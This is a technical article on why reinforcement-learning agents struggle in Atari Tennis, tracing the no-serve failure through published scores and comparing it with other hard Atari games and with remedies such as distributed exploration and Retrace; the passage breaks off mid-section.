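In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, an agent may need thousands of actions to reach its first positive reward, and Machado and colleagues consider random exploration very unlikely to find that reward within the usual 200 million frames. The agent therefore has almost nothing to learn from, and its estimates give it little reason to prefer one action over another.

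A Tennis agent gets plenty of information. The random player of Bellemare and colleagues lost its 24 points within the five-minute limit, so each point took at most 12.5 seconds on average. At that pace, an agent that played at random for 200 million frames would finish more than 260,000 points. If it won one point in 121, it would win about 2,200 of them. This estimate is rough because it combines two different random players, and the one from 2012 won less often, but it shows that the agent would have some successes to learn from. The difficulty is that losses outnumber them by more than a hundred to one, so the agent learns mostly from losing.

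For this reason, Machado and colleagues class Tennis and the jungle adventure Pitfall! as even harder than games in which the first reward is merely far away. An agent that keeps moving at random in Montezuma's Revenge retains its small chance of finding a reward, but in Tennis each lost point lowers the agent's estimate of the value of serving, the only action that can lead to a win. An agent that follows its estimates therefore serves less and less. If it happens to win a point, it learns that winning is possible, but serving still has a negative expected reward until it can win more than half the points.

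## What agents have scored in Tennis since 2012

Agents' results in Tennis range from losing nearly every point to winning nearly every point. The best agents have scored close to perfect since 2020, while others still score 0 or lose. The same algorithm can do well in one paper and badly in another, so a single score is weak evidence of how well it plays Tennis.

### The published scores

The learning agents of 2012 scored −0.1 or −0.2, and the table below starts with DQN in 2015. Mnih and colleagues published DQN's first score. Nair and colleagues added its score with human starts and tested Gorila with and without them. Van Hasselt and colleagues also tested Double DQN under both conditions. *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* contains the remaining scores from 2015, including a second set for DQN. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues published the 2020 scores.

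The 2025 scores come from *Deep Double Q-learning* (Nagarajan, White and Machado, 2025), which compares Double DQN with three versions of a new method, DDQL. The 2026 scores come from *Unifying Model-Free Efficiency and Model-Based Representations via Latent Dynamics* (2026), which introduces an agent called ULD, and from *Test-Time Perturbation Learning with Delayed Feedback for Vision-Language-Action Models*.

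With an ordinary start, the agent plays from the beginning of the match. In the 2015 and 2020 tests, it first did nothing for a random number of steps, up to 30, which varied the opening. Researchers call these no-op starts.

| Year | Agent | Ordinary start | Human starts | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | DQN, first scores | −2.5 | −2.3 | 200 million frames |
| 2015 | Gorila | 10.9 | −0.7 | Up to 6 days with 100 parallel players, 5 runs |
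| 2015 | Double DQN, DQN's settings | 1.7 | 11.0 | 200 million frames |
| 2015 | Double DQN, adjusted settings | −22.8 | −7.8 | 200 million frames |
| 2015 | DQN, second scores | 12.2 | 11.1 | 200 million frames |
| 2015 | Duelling network | 5.1 | 4.4 | 200 million frames |
| 2015 | Prioritised replay | 0.0 | −5.3 | 200 million frames |
| 2015 | Prioritised replay and duelling network | 0.0 | −13.2 | 200 million frames |
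| 2020 | R2D2 | 7.93 | – | Billions of frames |
| 2020 | R2D2 with the Retrace loss | 24.00 | – | Billions of frames |
| 2020 | Never Give Up | 11.06 | – | Billions of frames |
| 2020 | MuZero | 0.00 | – | Billions of frames |
| 2020 | Agent57 | 23.84 | – | Billions of frames |
| 2025 | Double DQN | 11.1 | – | 200 million frames, 5 runs |
| 2025 | DDQL, mostly shared network | 22.6 | – | 200 million frames, 5 runs |
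| 2025 | DDQL, partly shared network | 13.3 | – | 200 million frames, 5 runs |
| 2025 | DDQL, separate networks | −3.5 | – | 200 million frames, 5 runs |
| 2026 | DQN | −21 | – | 10 million frames, 10 runs |
| 2026 | PPO | −20 | – | 10 million frames, 10 runs |
| 2026 | DreamerV3 | −3 | – | 10 million frames, 10 runs |
| 2026 | Rainbow | −1 | – | 10 million frames, 10 runs |
| 2026 | ULD | 0 | – | 10 million frames, 10 runs |
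| 2026 | JAT | −11.9 | – | Recorded play from many tasks |
| 2026 | JAT, adjusted during the test | −13.3 | – | Recorded play from many tasks |

Several of these agents build on DQN. The duelling network separately estimates how good the situation is and how much better or worse each action would be. Rainbow combines several improvements to DQN, and R2D2 adds a memory of earlier screens. The Retrace loss uses a different method to compute training targets from old experience. Never Give Up adds a reward for reaching situations the agent has rarely encountered. PPO, by contrast, adjusts its policy directly, and DreamerV3 learns a model of the game and trains inside it.

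Of the 24 scores with an ordinary start, three are near −24, nine are within about 3.5 points of 0, and three are near 24. The other nine fall between these groups.

The agents that scored near −24 would have done better by standing still. DQN and PPO probably scored this low in 2026 because they trained for only ten million frames. That is about 46 hours of play, which may not be enough for an agent to learn even that serving loses points. Short training does not explain the −22.8 scored by Double DQN, which trained for twenty times as long.

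R2D2 with the Retrace loss won every point, and Agent57 won nearly every point. DDQL's score of 22.6 is in some ways more surprising, because it trained on only DQN's usual 200 million frames and explored by taking occasional random actions, with no extra reward for trying something new. This shows that an agent can learn to serve with ordinary epsilon-greedy exploration, although most of the agents in the table that relied on it scored far lower.

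### Scores of exactly zero

MuZero averaged 0.00 in Tennis, one of the 51 games in which it counts as better than the human tester. Tennis would not be among them if the condition were to beat the built-in opponent.

An agent that never serves scores 0, but so does one that wins as many points as it loses. An agent could also score 0 by returning every ball without ever beating the opponent, so that the first rally never ends.

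An agent that plays exactly as well as its opponent is unlikely to average exactly 0.00. A set between two equally strong players lasts about 68 points, and the final margin typically varies by about 8 points in either direction. Over 100 such sets, the total margin would typically vary by about 82 points in either direction, and the chance of a total of exactly 0 is about one in 200. The chance would be even smaller for an agent slightly better or worse than its opponent.

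An endless rally is harder to rule out, but the random player's results suggest that the opponent misses about one ball in 120, so it would probably lose a few points in a half-hour match. Never serving is therefore the most plausible explanation for MuZero's score, but only a recording of its matches or a count of the points played could confirm it.

The results from human starts also suggest that the two agents with prioritised replay had merely learned not to serve. Both scored 0.0 from an ordinary start, but lost by 5.3 and 13.2 points when they took over from a person in the middle of a match. Agents that could rally as well as their opponent should not have lost so badly. An agent that never serves never gets past the first game, so it may not have learned to wait in later positions. It might then serve and lose points it would have avoided at the start.

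The adjusted Double DQN shows the opposite pattern. The same trained agent lost by 22.8 points with an ordinary start and by 7.8 with human starts. Matches from human starts are shorter because part of the set is already over, but this explains little of the difference, since random play lost by 21.4 points from the same positions, only 2.4 fewer than with an ordinary start. The agent must have behaved differently in some of these positions, perhaps by not serving.

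Agents still sometimes score 0. ULD did so in 2026, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0 to 0, so its ten runs must have had almost the same score. Ten agents that were really playing tennis would be unlikely to get such similar scores.

A similar agreement appears in *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026), which compares five methods that learn from recorded data. Four have normalised Tennis scores between 0.642 and 0.644, while the fifth has 0.200. The four may all have ended up with the same simple behaviour, though the scores alone do not show what it was. On the usual scale, 0.64 would mean a loss by about 14 points. Four methods are unlikely to agree so closely on such a loss, so the paper may well use different reference scores.

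Sticky actions do not prevent a no-serve policy either. In this test setting, which Nagarajan and colleagues used, the game repeats the agent's previous action a quarter of the time instead of carrying out its new choice. They point out that in Breakout, where the player has to press the button to launch a new ball, repeating earlier actions cannot launch the ball if the agent never chooses to press the button. The same reasoning applies to the serve in Tennis.

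### Different results from the same algorithm

DQN has scored −2.5, 12.2 and −21 in Tennis with an ordinary start. The −21 came after much shorter training. The other two scores came after training of the same length, but −2.5 is a narrow loss to the built-in opponent and 12.2 is a comfortable win.

Nair and colleagues list another figure, −1.6, for the DQN test whose original score was −2.5. Their table also gives −1.6 as DQN's score in Ice Hockey, so the Tennis figure may be a copying error. The discrepancy makes little difference to the comparison.

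Double DQN's scores vary even more, from −22.8 to 11.1. Van Hasselt and colleagues adjusted their settings and improved the results overall, but wrote in a footnote that one change, reducing epsilon during training from 0.1 to 0.01, "seemed to hurt rather than help" in Tennis. That would make sense, because an agent that has stopped serving gets practice only through random actions, and with the lower epsilon it takes only a tenth as many.

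The 2025 results count against this explanation. Nagarajan and colleagues also reduced epsilon to 0.01 and kept most of the adjusted settings, but their Double DQN won by 11.1 points on average. A low epsilon therefore does not rule out success, though it may make it less likely. The team used a different optimiser, the procedure that turns errors into changes to the network, and a different measure of error, and either might have mattered. Chance may also explain the difference, since their score is an average of five runs, some of which may have gone much worse than others.

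Another possible cause is overestimation, the problem that Double DQN was meant to reduce. DQN uses its highest estimate of an action's value to set the training target. When the estimates contain errors, the highest one is often too high, which makes the target too high as well. Van Hasselt and colleagues proved that this happens when all actions are equally good and the estimates are right on average but not all correct.

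Waiting to serve in Tennis is close to that situation, because all nine actions without the button have a true value of 0. Suppose that errors raise the highest estimate by a small amount b at every update. The estimated value of waiting, v, then settles where

v = 0.99 · (v + b)

which gives v = 99b. An error of only 0.001 would raise the value of waiting to about 0.1. This is a simplified calculation, because a real network's errors change during training and also affect the value of serving. But it shows how overestimation could make refusing to serve look better than it is.

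Double DQN reduces overestimation by choosing the best next action with the current network and taking that action's value from the older target network. With DQN's own settings, it scored 1.7 in Tennis, compared with −2.5 for DQN. With human starts, it scored 11.0, compared with −2.3 for DQN. Training differed only in how the target was calculated, so these results fit the explanation that overestimation lowered DQN's scores.

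Other results do not fit the idea that overestimation explains the poor scores. DQN scored 12.2 in the second set of tests without correcting for overestimation. In 2025, the version of DDQL with separate networks, which generally overestimated least and often underestimated, had the lowest Tennis score of the four agents. Overestimation may contribute to the difficulty of Tennis, but reducing it does not reliably produce an agent that wins.

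### Averages that hide different runs

Training begins with random network weights and random actions, so two runs of the same algorithm can develop differently. Tennis magnifies these differences. An agent that happens to get good at rallies early can go on to win nearly everything, while in another run the agent settles on not serving. The average may then be a score that no run achieved.

The 2025 study of DDQL illustrates how much an average can hide. In DDQL, the agent learns two sets of action values. Each set chooses the best next action for its own training target, and the other set supplies that action's value. In the main version, the two sets share everything except the last layer of the network. A second version shares only the layers that process the image, and a third uses two separate networks.

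Nagarajan and colleagues trained each version of DDQL, along with Double DQN, five times on each of 57 games, for 50 million steps (200 million frames) per run. All agents could use all 18 actions, which makes no difference in Tennis. The scores are averages over the last three evaluations of each run. The main version of DDQL did better than Double DQN in 47 games, including Tennis, where it scored 22.6 and Double DQN scored 11.1.

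Five runs averaging 22.6 have a total of 113 points. No run can score above 24, so even if four of them scored 24, the fifth must have scored at least 17. Every run of this version therefore learned to beat the opponent clearly.

The other averages are compatible with very different sets of runs:

| Average of five runs | One possibility | Another possibility |
|---|---|---|
| 13.3 | Five runs at about 13 | Three at about 22 and two at 0 |
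| 11.1 | Five runs at about 11 | Four at about 20 and one at −24 |
| −3.5 | Four runs at 0 and one at about −18 | Two at 24 and three at about −22 |

These are examples, not the actual results of the runs. Nagarajan and colleagues also plot a separate learning curve for every run, which can help distinguish an algorithm that is moderately good at Tennis from one that succeeds in some runs and fails in others. Averages alone cannot show this difference. The two cases call for different improvements, since an algorithm that sometimes wins every point already has the necessary ability and mainly needs to become more reliable.

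When runs are not plotted as separate curves, confidence intervals can help show how much they differed. In the 2026 comparison over ten runs, DreamerV3 averaged −3, with an interval from −11 to 0. The interval extends 8 points below the average but only 3 above it, which suggests that most runs ended near 0 while one or two scored far lower. Rainbow's interval, from −2 to 0, suggests that its runs were much more alike.

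A single run is especially risky as evidence in Tennis, because a second run could move an agent from one end of the scale to the other. Some researchers still use only one run per game. *Optimistic Policy Regularization* (2026) does so for 56 games, and advises caution when comparing overall scores from single runs across papers.

A single run can also produce a middling score if the agent wins some matches and loses others, or if a time limit ends play early. The first DQN and Double DQN tests with an ordinary start stopped after five minutes, as did Gorila's. A strong agent that plays long rallies would run out of time with a score well below 24.

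Longer matches may explain why Double DQN scored higher with human starts, where the agent takes over from a position in a person's game. It scored 1.7 points in matches of up to five minutes and 11.0 with human starts, where matches could last up to 30 minutes, including the person's part. At the pace of the shorter matches, 30 minutes would give about 10 points. Gorila's average, however, fell from 10.9 to −0.7 in the longer test. Its agents may have been good at the opening of a match but poor in unfamiliar positions from a person's game.

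### Comparison with the tester, the opponent and skilled players

Whether agents are worse than people at Tennis depends on which agent and which person are compared. Most agents score higher than the tester, who scored −8.3. Only five of the 24 scores with an ordinary start are lower: those of the adjusted Double DQN, the two versions of JAT, and DQN and PPO after short training. With human starts, the tester scored −6.7, and two of the eight agents did worse.

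One of those two, the adjusted Double DQN, lost by 7.8 points. That converts to 93 per cent of the tester's level, which would have counted as human-level under the 2015 threshold. By that standard, most published agents since DQN have played Tennis at human level.

*Test-Time Perturbation Learning with Delayed Feedback for Vision-Language-Action Models* converts JAT's score of −11.9 to 0.37, or 37 per cent, but the usual reference scores give 77 per cent. Entering the tester's score as 8.3 instead of −8.3 produces the lower figure. The same change accounts for the adjusted version's figure of 0.33, which should be 0.68. The paper therefore seems to have dropped a minus sign and so treated the tester's losing score as a winning one. JAT did play worse than the tester, but by less than half the margin that the published figure implies.

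Beating the built-in opponent is a harder test. Eleven of the 24 scores are above 0, four are 0, and nine are below 0. An agent can average above 0 without winning most of its sets. R2D2 with the Retrace loss scored 24.00, which is possible only if it won every set without losing a point. The averages of Agent57 and the main version of DDQL are also high enough that they can have lost few sets, if any.

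No score in the table comes from a skilled Tennis player, so we can't compare the agents with one directly. But nobody can score more than 24 against the built-in opponent, so a skilled person could at most equal the best agents. The scores do not show who would win if a person and an agent played each other. The agents learned against a single computer opponent, and a shot that always beats it might be easy for a person to return. A match in the two-player version of the game would be a better test.

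People still learn faster than agents. The tester lost by 8.3 points after about two hours of practice, while DQN and PPO lost by 20 points or more after 46 hours. ULD reached a score of 0 in the same time, but probably without learning to play. The main version of DDQL learned to win reliably within 200 million frames, but that is still far more practice than the tester had.

Scores from agents trained on one game also do not indicate how well general-purpose systems play. *AtariBench* (2026) reports that vision-language models, which can interpret images and text, still perform worse than specialised agents on Atari games.

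## Other games where agents score low, and the different causes

In Tennis, an agent can get stuck because refusing to serve is safer than playing. Agents score low in other Atari games for different reasons. Random play may almost never reach the first reward, or the reward may come too late for the agent to connect it with its actions. Training can also distort the size of rewards, and an agent can settle for a small reward it has learned to collect repeatedly.

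The table gives an example of each cause. The Bowling score of 30 is from Rainbow-IQN, an extension of Rainbow that Toromanoff and colleagues built and tested. The other scores come from Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues.

| Cause | Game | Random play | Tester | A low-scoring agent | Agent57 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward out of reach | Montezuma's Revenge | 0 | 4,753 | 0 (MuZero) | 9,352 |
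| Reward out of reach, with penalties on the way | Pitfall! | −229 | 6,464 | 0 (MuZero) | 18,756 |
| Delayed reward | Skiing | −17,098 | −4,337 | −29,968 (MuZero) | −4,203 |
| Reward distorted in training | Bowling | 23 | 161 | 30 (Rainbow-IQN) | 251 |
| Small reward repeated | Bank Heist | 14 | 753 | 1,279 (MuZero) | 23,072 |

Agent57 beat the tester in all five games, so none of these causes makes a game impossible to learn. MuZero also beat the tester in Bank Heist, but its score there is low compared with what people have achieved.

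### Rewards out of reach: Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall!

Montezuma's Revenge is a maze of rooms full of traps, and the first reward is a key in the opening room. *Playing Atari Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Human Checkpoint Replay* (Hosu and Rebedea, 2016) describes the route to it: the player climbs down two ladders, crosses the room on a hanging platform, jumps over a monster and climbs up a third ladder. The player must then go back almost to the start to open a door with the key.

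Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues write that an agent may need hundreds of actions to reach a first reward in games like this, while Machado and colleagues write of thousands. An agent that explores at random picks each action independently of the one before. Hosu and Rebedea point out that a person on a ladder, by contrast, presses only "up" and "down", because people already know what ladders are for.

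Random play occasionally earns a reward. In 2012 tests by Bellemare and colleagues, the random player averaged 0.3 points and the best learning method 10.7. But these successes are too rare for an agent to learn much from them, and standing still carries no penalty. An agent that stands still also fills its replay memory with useless records.

In *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016) tested whether agents score low on Montezuma's Revenge because they explore too little. They gave a DQN agent an extra ("intrinsic") reward for reaching situations it had rarely seen. After 50 million frames, this agent had visited 15 of the 24 rooms on the first level, while an agent without the extra reward had visited two.

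Pitfall! adds a further difficulty, because the player can lose points on the way to the first treasure. Random play averages −229. Toromanoff and colleagues compare the game with Tennis because the risk of losing points leads agents to do nothing in both. Intrinsic rewards were less effective in Pitfall! than in Montezuma's Revenge. In *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017), two agents with intrinsic rewards both scored 0 in Pitfall! but averaged 3,706 and 2,514 points in Montezuma's Revenge.

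A raw score of 0 gives very different human-normalised scores in Pitfall! and Tennis. In Pitfall! it is about 3 per cent of the tester's level, because the tester scored thousands of points. In Tennis it is 154 per cent, because the tester lost. The human-normalised score therefore shows the agent's failure in Pitfall! but not in Tennis.

### The 2016 grouping of games by exploration difficulty

Bellemare and colleagues also sorted the Atari games by how hard they are to explore. They called a game easy if local exploration, such as epsilon-greedy, is enough to find a high-scoring policy, and hard otherwise. They divided the easy games by whether the agent finds a "score exploit", a way to maximise the score without playing the game as intended. They divided the hard games by how often they give rewards.

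| Group | Number of games | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Easy, no score exploit | 28 | Pong, Boxing, Double Dunk, Bowling, Skiing |
| Easy, score exploit | 8 | Kangaroo, Krull, Kung-Fu Master |
| Hard, dense rewards | 10 | Ms. Pac-Man, Bank Heist, Surround |
| Hard, sparse rewards | 7 | Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall!, Private Eye |

Tennis is not in any of these groups. *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* reprints the full list, which contains 53 of the Atari-57 games and omits Tennis, Time Pilot, Video Pinball and Yars' Revenge.

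Tennis is hard to classify. Epsilon-greedy exploration usually fails there, which suggests that it is a hard-exploration game. But its rewards are neither simply dense nor sparse, because a beginner often receives −1 and almost never +1.

The results from 2016 also suggest that Tennis differs from the games with sparse rewards. Bellemare and colleagues added their intrinsic reward to A3C, an agent that learns from several games running in parallel. The agent's average score rose from 0.06 to 142.5 points in Montezuma's Revenge but fell from −12.4 to −20.5 in Tennis. The Tennis score may have fallen because the extra reward encouraged the agent to play points that it then lost.

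The grouping does not reliably show which games agents play badly. The 2017 reprint describes the largest group as games in which agents like DQN reach human level or better. That group includes Bowling and Skiing, yet DQN averaged about 30 points in Bowling in the 2016 tests and did worse than random play in Skiing. Both games pose problems other than exploration.

### Delayed reward: Skiing

In Skiing, the player skis downhill through a series of gates as fast as possible. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues explain that each missed gate adds five seconds to the time, and that the agent receives its reward only at the end, in proportion to the total time. The scores appear to be negative times in hundredths of a second. If so, the best possible run takes 33 seconds, the tester took 43, random play takes 171 and MuZero took almost 300.

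In Skiing, an agent that misses the first gate receives the penalty only at the finish, about half a minute and nearly 500 decisions later. The final reward does not identify which of those decisions lost time. Discounting also makes the penalty very small. With a discount factor of 0.99 and 15 decisions a second, a reward 480 steps away keeps only 0.8 per cent of its value, so a five-second penalty counts for only as much as an undiscounted penalty of 0.04 seconds.

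MuZero did much worse than random play, which suggests that something was pushing it in the wrong direction. Discounting could have this effect. If a run lasts t seconds and the whole reward comes at the end, its discounted value at the start is

V(t) = −100t · γ^(15t)

A longer run has a larger penalty, but the penalty also comes later and is discounted more. With γ = 0.99, the discounting outweighs the larger penalty for any run longer than 6.6 seconds. A perfect run is worth about −24, while a one-minute run is worth −0.7, so an agent that maximises this value should ski as slowly as it can. With γ = 0.997, the turning point is 22 seconds, which is still shorter than the fastest possible run. With γ = 0.9999, it is 11 minutes, so the agent has a reason to ski faster.

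Reward clipping makes the problem worse because it changes the final reward to −1 however long the run takes. The agent can then improve its discounted value only by delaying the finish.

This calculation is simplified, but it fits the results. DQN, which trains with clipped rewards, averaged −26,402 and −27,973 under two test settings in 2016. Toromanoff and colleagues found that Rainbow also did worse than random play. When Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues trained a version of R2D2 with a discount factor of 0.9999, it scored −4,596. They write that this agent surpassed the tester, although its average in their table is slightly below the tester's −4,337. The same discount factor made training unstable when they used it for all games. Agent57, which can choose between discount factors, needed 78 billion frames, or about 41 years of continuous play, to pass the tester in Skiing.

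### Distorted reward: Bowling

A perfect game of Bowling scores 300, and the human tester averaged 161. Rainbow-IQN scored 29.4 after ten million frames and 29.9 after 200 million, so it learned almost nothing in between. In 2012, the best player that only repeated a single action scored 30.0.

Toromanoff and colleagues attribute low scores in Bowling to reward clipping, which gives the agent the same reward whether one pin falls or ten. *Observe and Look Further* (2018) gives the example of a single-throw game, in which any policy that hits at least one pin would be optimal.

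Clipping can even make a strike earn less reward than two weak throws. A player normally has two throws per turn, but a strike knocks down all ten pins and ends the turn. If each throw that hits something brings a reward of +1, a strike earns +1 and two weak throws earn +2. Over a full game of ten turns, an agent could then earn the maximum clipped reward of 20 by knocking down only 20 pins, which gives a real score below that of random play. Toromanoff and colleagues report that their agent learned to avoid strikes and spares.

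Clipping is probably not the only cause of low scores in Bowling. In the 2016 tests, A3C scored 35 points without an intrinsic reward and 76 with one. Both versions used clipped rewards, so better exploration helped even with clipping. The two search programs of 2012 scored only about 25, although they used the unclipped game score and a perfect copy of the game. One of them looked up to five seconds ahead, which may have been too short to link a throw with its result.

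Researchers still clip rewards in Atari training. The agents in *Optimistic Policy Regularization* (2026) learned from rewards clipped to −1, 0 and +1, but their reported scores used the game's unclipped rewards. An agent can therefore earn more clipped reward in training without raising its reported score.

### Repeating a small reward: Bank Heist

In Bank Heist, the player drives a getaway car through mazes and robs banks. Toromanoff and colleagues found that their agent had discovered a bonus that reappeared whenever it changed level, and that it kept collecting this bonus until the game timed out. They saw similar loops in Elevator Action, Kangaroo, Krull and Tutankham.

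An agent in such a loop receives plenty of reward, which it would give up while trying anything else. Suppose it gets +1 every 50 steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, the loop is worth about 1.5. Another part of the game might offer +1 every 25 steps, which is worth 3.5 on arrival. If the agent gets no reward on the way, leaving has the higher discounted value only if the journey takes fewer than 82 steps, or about five and a half seconds. For a longer journey, staying has the higher value, even though leaving would eventually double the rate of reward. Clipping adds to the problem when the distant rewards are larger.

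Comparing an agent with the tester does not always reveal this kind of failure. In Bank Heist, MuZero's 1,279 points are 171 per cent of the tester's level, so its capped score is 100 per cent. Toromanoff and colleagues list a human record of 82,058 points. On a scale from random play to that record, MuZero reached about 1.5 per cent. It missed most of the available points, though the score does not show whether it was also repeating a bonus.

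A related problem in River Raid is that shooting a fuel container brings points immediately, whereas collecting the fuel lets the player fly on and score more later. Toromanoff and colleagues found that agents do not learn that fuel is useful and soon run out. An agent has to work out from the rewards that an aircraft needs fuel, which a person is likely to understand at once.

### Why other sports games are easier than Tennis

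Agents get stuck in Tennis because play cannot begin without them and, as beginners, they almost never win a point. The other sports games meet these two conditions to different degrees.

The first four columns of scores below come from 2012 tests by Bellemare and colleagues. The search program, UCT, used a copy of the game to try promising sequences of actions up to five seconds ahead. MuZero's scores come from Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues.

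| Game | Best single repeated action | The same with 5% random moves | Random play | Search program | MuZero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tennis | 0 | −0.3 | −24.0 | 2.8 | 0.0 |
| Double Dunk | 0 | −20.3 | −15.6 | 24.0 | 23.9 |
| Ice Hockey | −1 | −6.5 | −14.8 | 39.4 | 67.0 |
| Boxing | −25 | −10.1 | −1.5 | 100 | 100 |
| Fishing Derby | −99 | −97.2 | −93.8 | 37.8 | 91.2 |

In Double Dunk, as in Tennis, a player can avoid losing by refusing to play, but this is much harder to keep up. When the player that repeats one action makes a few random moves, its score falls from 0 to −20.3, compared with a fall of only 0.3 in Tennis. Presumably a random move starts play, and the player then keeps losing points. An agent that uses epsilon-greedy exploration makes random moves throughout training, so it cannot easily settle into doing nothing. The learning agents of 2012 scored between −13.1 and −23.2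 in Double Dunk, but all stayed close to 0 in Tennis.

Winning points also seems to require less foresight in Double Dunk than in Tennis. The search program, which looks five seconds ahead, scored 24.0 in Double Dunk but only 2.8 in Tennis. A basketball attack may succeed within five seconds, whereas a tennis player may need a longer rally to beat the opponent. MuZero, which also plans ahead, won Double Dunk by nearly 24 points but scored 0 in Tennis.

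Passive play is fairly successful in Ice Hockey too. An agent that repeats the best single action loses by only one goal, while one that plays randomly loses by almost 15. But the opponent can score without the player's help, so an agent has no completely safe option and can still gain by learning to defend and attack.

The Ice Hockey result also casts doubt on DQN's "human-level" score in that game. DQN lost by 1.6 goals, slightly more than a player that repeats one action. Such a player could have counted as human-level without ever reacting to the puck, because a score of −1 would be 84 per cent of the tester's level, above the 2015 threshold of 75 per cent.

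In Boxing, the opponent attacks whatever the agent does, and repeating any one action loses by at least 25 points. Random play loses by only 1.5, so an untrained agent must be landing almost as many punches as it takes. It therefore gets frequent positive and negative rewards and can improve gradually. One of the learning methods of 2012 already won by 44 points.

Fishing Derby is harder for a beginner, but an agent can't limit its losses there by doing nothing. Repeating any single action loses by about 99 points. Random play loses by 93.8, which suggests that it collects around five points per match if the opponent gets 99. That is far more success than random play has in Tennis, where it wins about one point every five matches. Any fish the agent learns to catch improves its score, and it has no safer alternative.

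### Defensive play in a 2025 tennis simulator

An agent can also become very defensive in a game where it has to serve. *Learning Tennis Strategy Through Curriculum-Based Dueling Double Deep Q-Networks* (Mohan, 2025) describes an agent trained in a tennis simulator unrelated to the Atari game. The agent receives 18 numbers, including the score, the rally length and both players' fatigue. It chooses from ten tactics, such as an aggressive groundstroke or a defensive lob, and the simulator draws the result at random from set probabilities.

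The trained agent won 98.2 per cent of 500 matches against an opponent of medium strength. It blocked about 94 per cent of the serves it received, and about 60 to 63 per cent of its rally shots were defensive lobs. Mohan estimates that professionals block 20 to 30 per cent of returns and lob in 5 to 15 per cent of rally shots.

The rewards differ from those in Atari Tennis in several ways:

| Event | Atari Tennis | 2025 simulator |
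|---|---|---|
| Winning a point | +1 | +1, plus bonuses for important points, long rallies and aggressive winners |
| Losing a point | −1 | −1, or −0.8 after an aggressive shot |
| Keeping the rally going | 0 | +0.05 per shot |
| Refusing to serve | 0 | Not possible |

Mohan attributes the defensive style mainly to the penalty for losing points, but the reward for continuing a rally may matter more. In the simulator, a lob has a 6 per cent chance of winning the point, a 5 per cent chance of losing it and an 89 per cent chance of continuing the rally. For an aggressive groundstroke, the chances are 16, 15 and 69 per cent. A player who only lobs therefore keeps the rally going for about eight shots on average and earns 0.40 in continuation rewards, compared with 0.11 for a player who only attacks.

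A rally of lobs is worth about 0.50 and a rally of aggressive shots about 0.45, ignoring fatigue, discounting and the bonuses for long rallies and important points. Without the reward for continuing, they would be worth 0.09 and 0.34, so attacking would be better.

The size of the penalty for losing a point explains the style less well. An earlier version of the simulator had a penalty of −5 per lost point, and the agent blocked 87 per cent of returns. Mohan reduced the penalty to −1, added the other rewards and reported a more balanced style, but the final agent blocked even more often.

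Defence in the simulator also differs from the no-serve policy in Atari Tennis because it wins matches. The simulated opponent does not adapt, so the agent can repeat the same safe shots until the opponent makes a mistake. The no-serve policy never gives the Atari opponent a chance to miss.

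## Methods that get an agent to its first winning points

An agent learning Tennis stops serving because it loses, and so misses the practice it needs to start winning. Some methods keep the agent practicing while it is still weak, and others give it some skill before it starts. The two-player version of the game penalizes refusing to serve. More than one of these approaches has produced nearly perfect scores, but researchers have seldom tested in Tennis which part of a method was responsible.

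### Parallel players with different amounts of randomness

Once an agent has learned not to serve, it gets practice only from random button presses. One remedy is to run many players at once and make some of them act at random far more often than others. Horgan, Quan and colleagues (2018) presented such a system, Ape-X, in *Distributed Prioritized Experience Replay*. Each player has its own copy of the game and sends its experience to a shared replay memory. A central learner trains the network on samples from that memory and keeps sending the updated network back to the players.

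R2D2 keeps this arrangement and adds a memory of earlier screens. Kapturowski and colleagues reported in *Recurrent Experience Replay in Distributed Reinforcement Learning* that R2D2 was the first agent to exceed the human level in 52 of the Atari-57 games.

Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues use the rule of Horgan and colleagues for setting epsilon. With 256 players numbered from 0 to 255, player l gets

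ε = 0.4^(1 + 8·l/255)

The first player acts at random 40 per cent of the time, a player in the middle about 1 per cent and the last one about 0.03 per cent. These values stay fixed throughout training.

In Tennis, the first player therefore presses the button at random about three times a second, a player in the middle once every 13 seconds and the last player once every eight and a half minutes. Only 49 of the 256 players have an epsilon above 0.1, DQN's final value, but they take about three quarters of all the random actions. These 49 keep sending rallies to the shared memory even when the network's estimates are higher for waiting. The points they lose do not lower the published score, which comes from games played by a separate evaluator.

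The learner also trains more often on sequences where the network's estimates were badly wrong. This should help in Tennis, because a rally produces plenty of error, while a motionless screen with a correct estimate of 0 produces almost none. Prioritised replay is not enough by itself, since the agents that used it in 2015 scored exactly 0.

R2D2 averaged 7.93 in Tennis over three runs, with a spread of 11.36. If the spread is a standard deviation, scores of 24, −0.1 and −0.1 would give these two figures. Other combinations are possible, but it is plausible that one run learned to win every point and the other two learned not to serve. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues did not test the range of epsilon values separately in Tennis, so its contribution to R2D2's score is unknown.

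### Passing a won point back with Retrace

The same team also ran R2D2 with a different training target, Retrace, and left everything else unchanged. This version scored 24.00 in all three runs.

The original R2D2 computes its target from the rewards of the next few steps plus an estimate of what follows. If a player makes a random move during those steps and loses the point as a result, the target blames the earlier actions too. Retrace reduces this problem by giving each later step a weight, which is the product of one factor per action along the way:

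c = λ · min(1, π(a) / μ(a))

Here π(a) is the probability that the policy being learned would take the action, μ(a) is the probability with which the player took it, and λ is 0.95. The learned policy always takes the action with the highest estimate, so the factor is 0.95 if the player took that action and 0 otherwise. In the target, the network's own estimate therefore replaces the rewards that come after a random deviation.

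This could help in Tennis in two ways. First, a good serve is no longer penalized for a mistake later in the rally. Second, if the agent follows the learned policy for 20 steps before winning a point, the win enters the first stroke's target directly, with a weight of 0.36 before discounting. DQN's rule needs at least 20 separate updates to carry the reward back that far.

The comparison changes only one component, which is rare for Tennis, but it has only three runs of each version. If the original R2D2 has a one-in-three chance of succeeding in each run, it would succeed in all three about 4 per cent of the time. The advantage of Retrace is therefore likely but not certain.

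### Never Give Up and its reward for novelty

Never Give Up builds on R2D2 and adds an intrinsic reward, which combines novelty within the current episode with novelty over the agent's whole training:

intrinsic reward = r_episodic · min(max(α, 1), 5)

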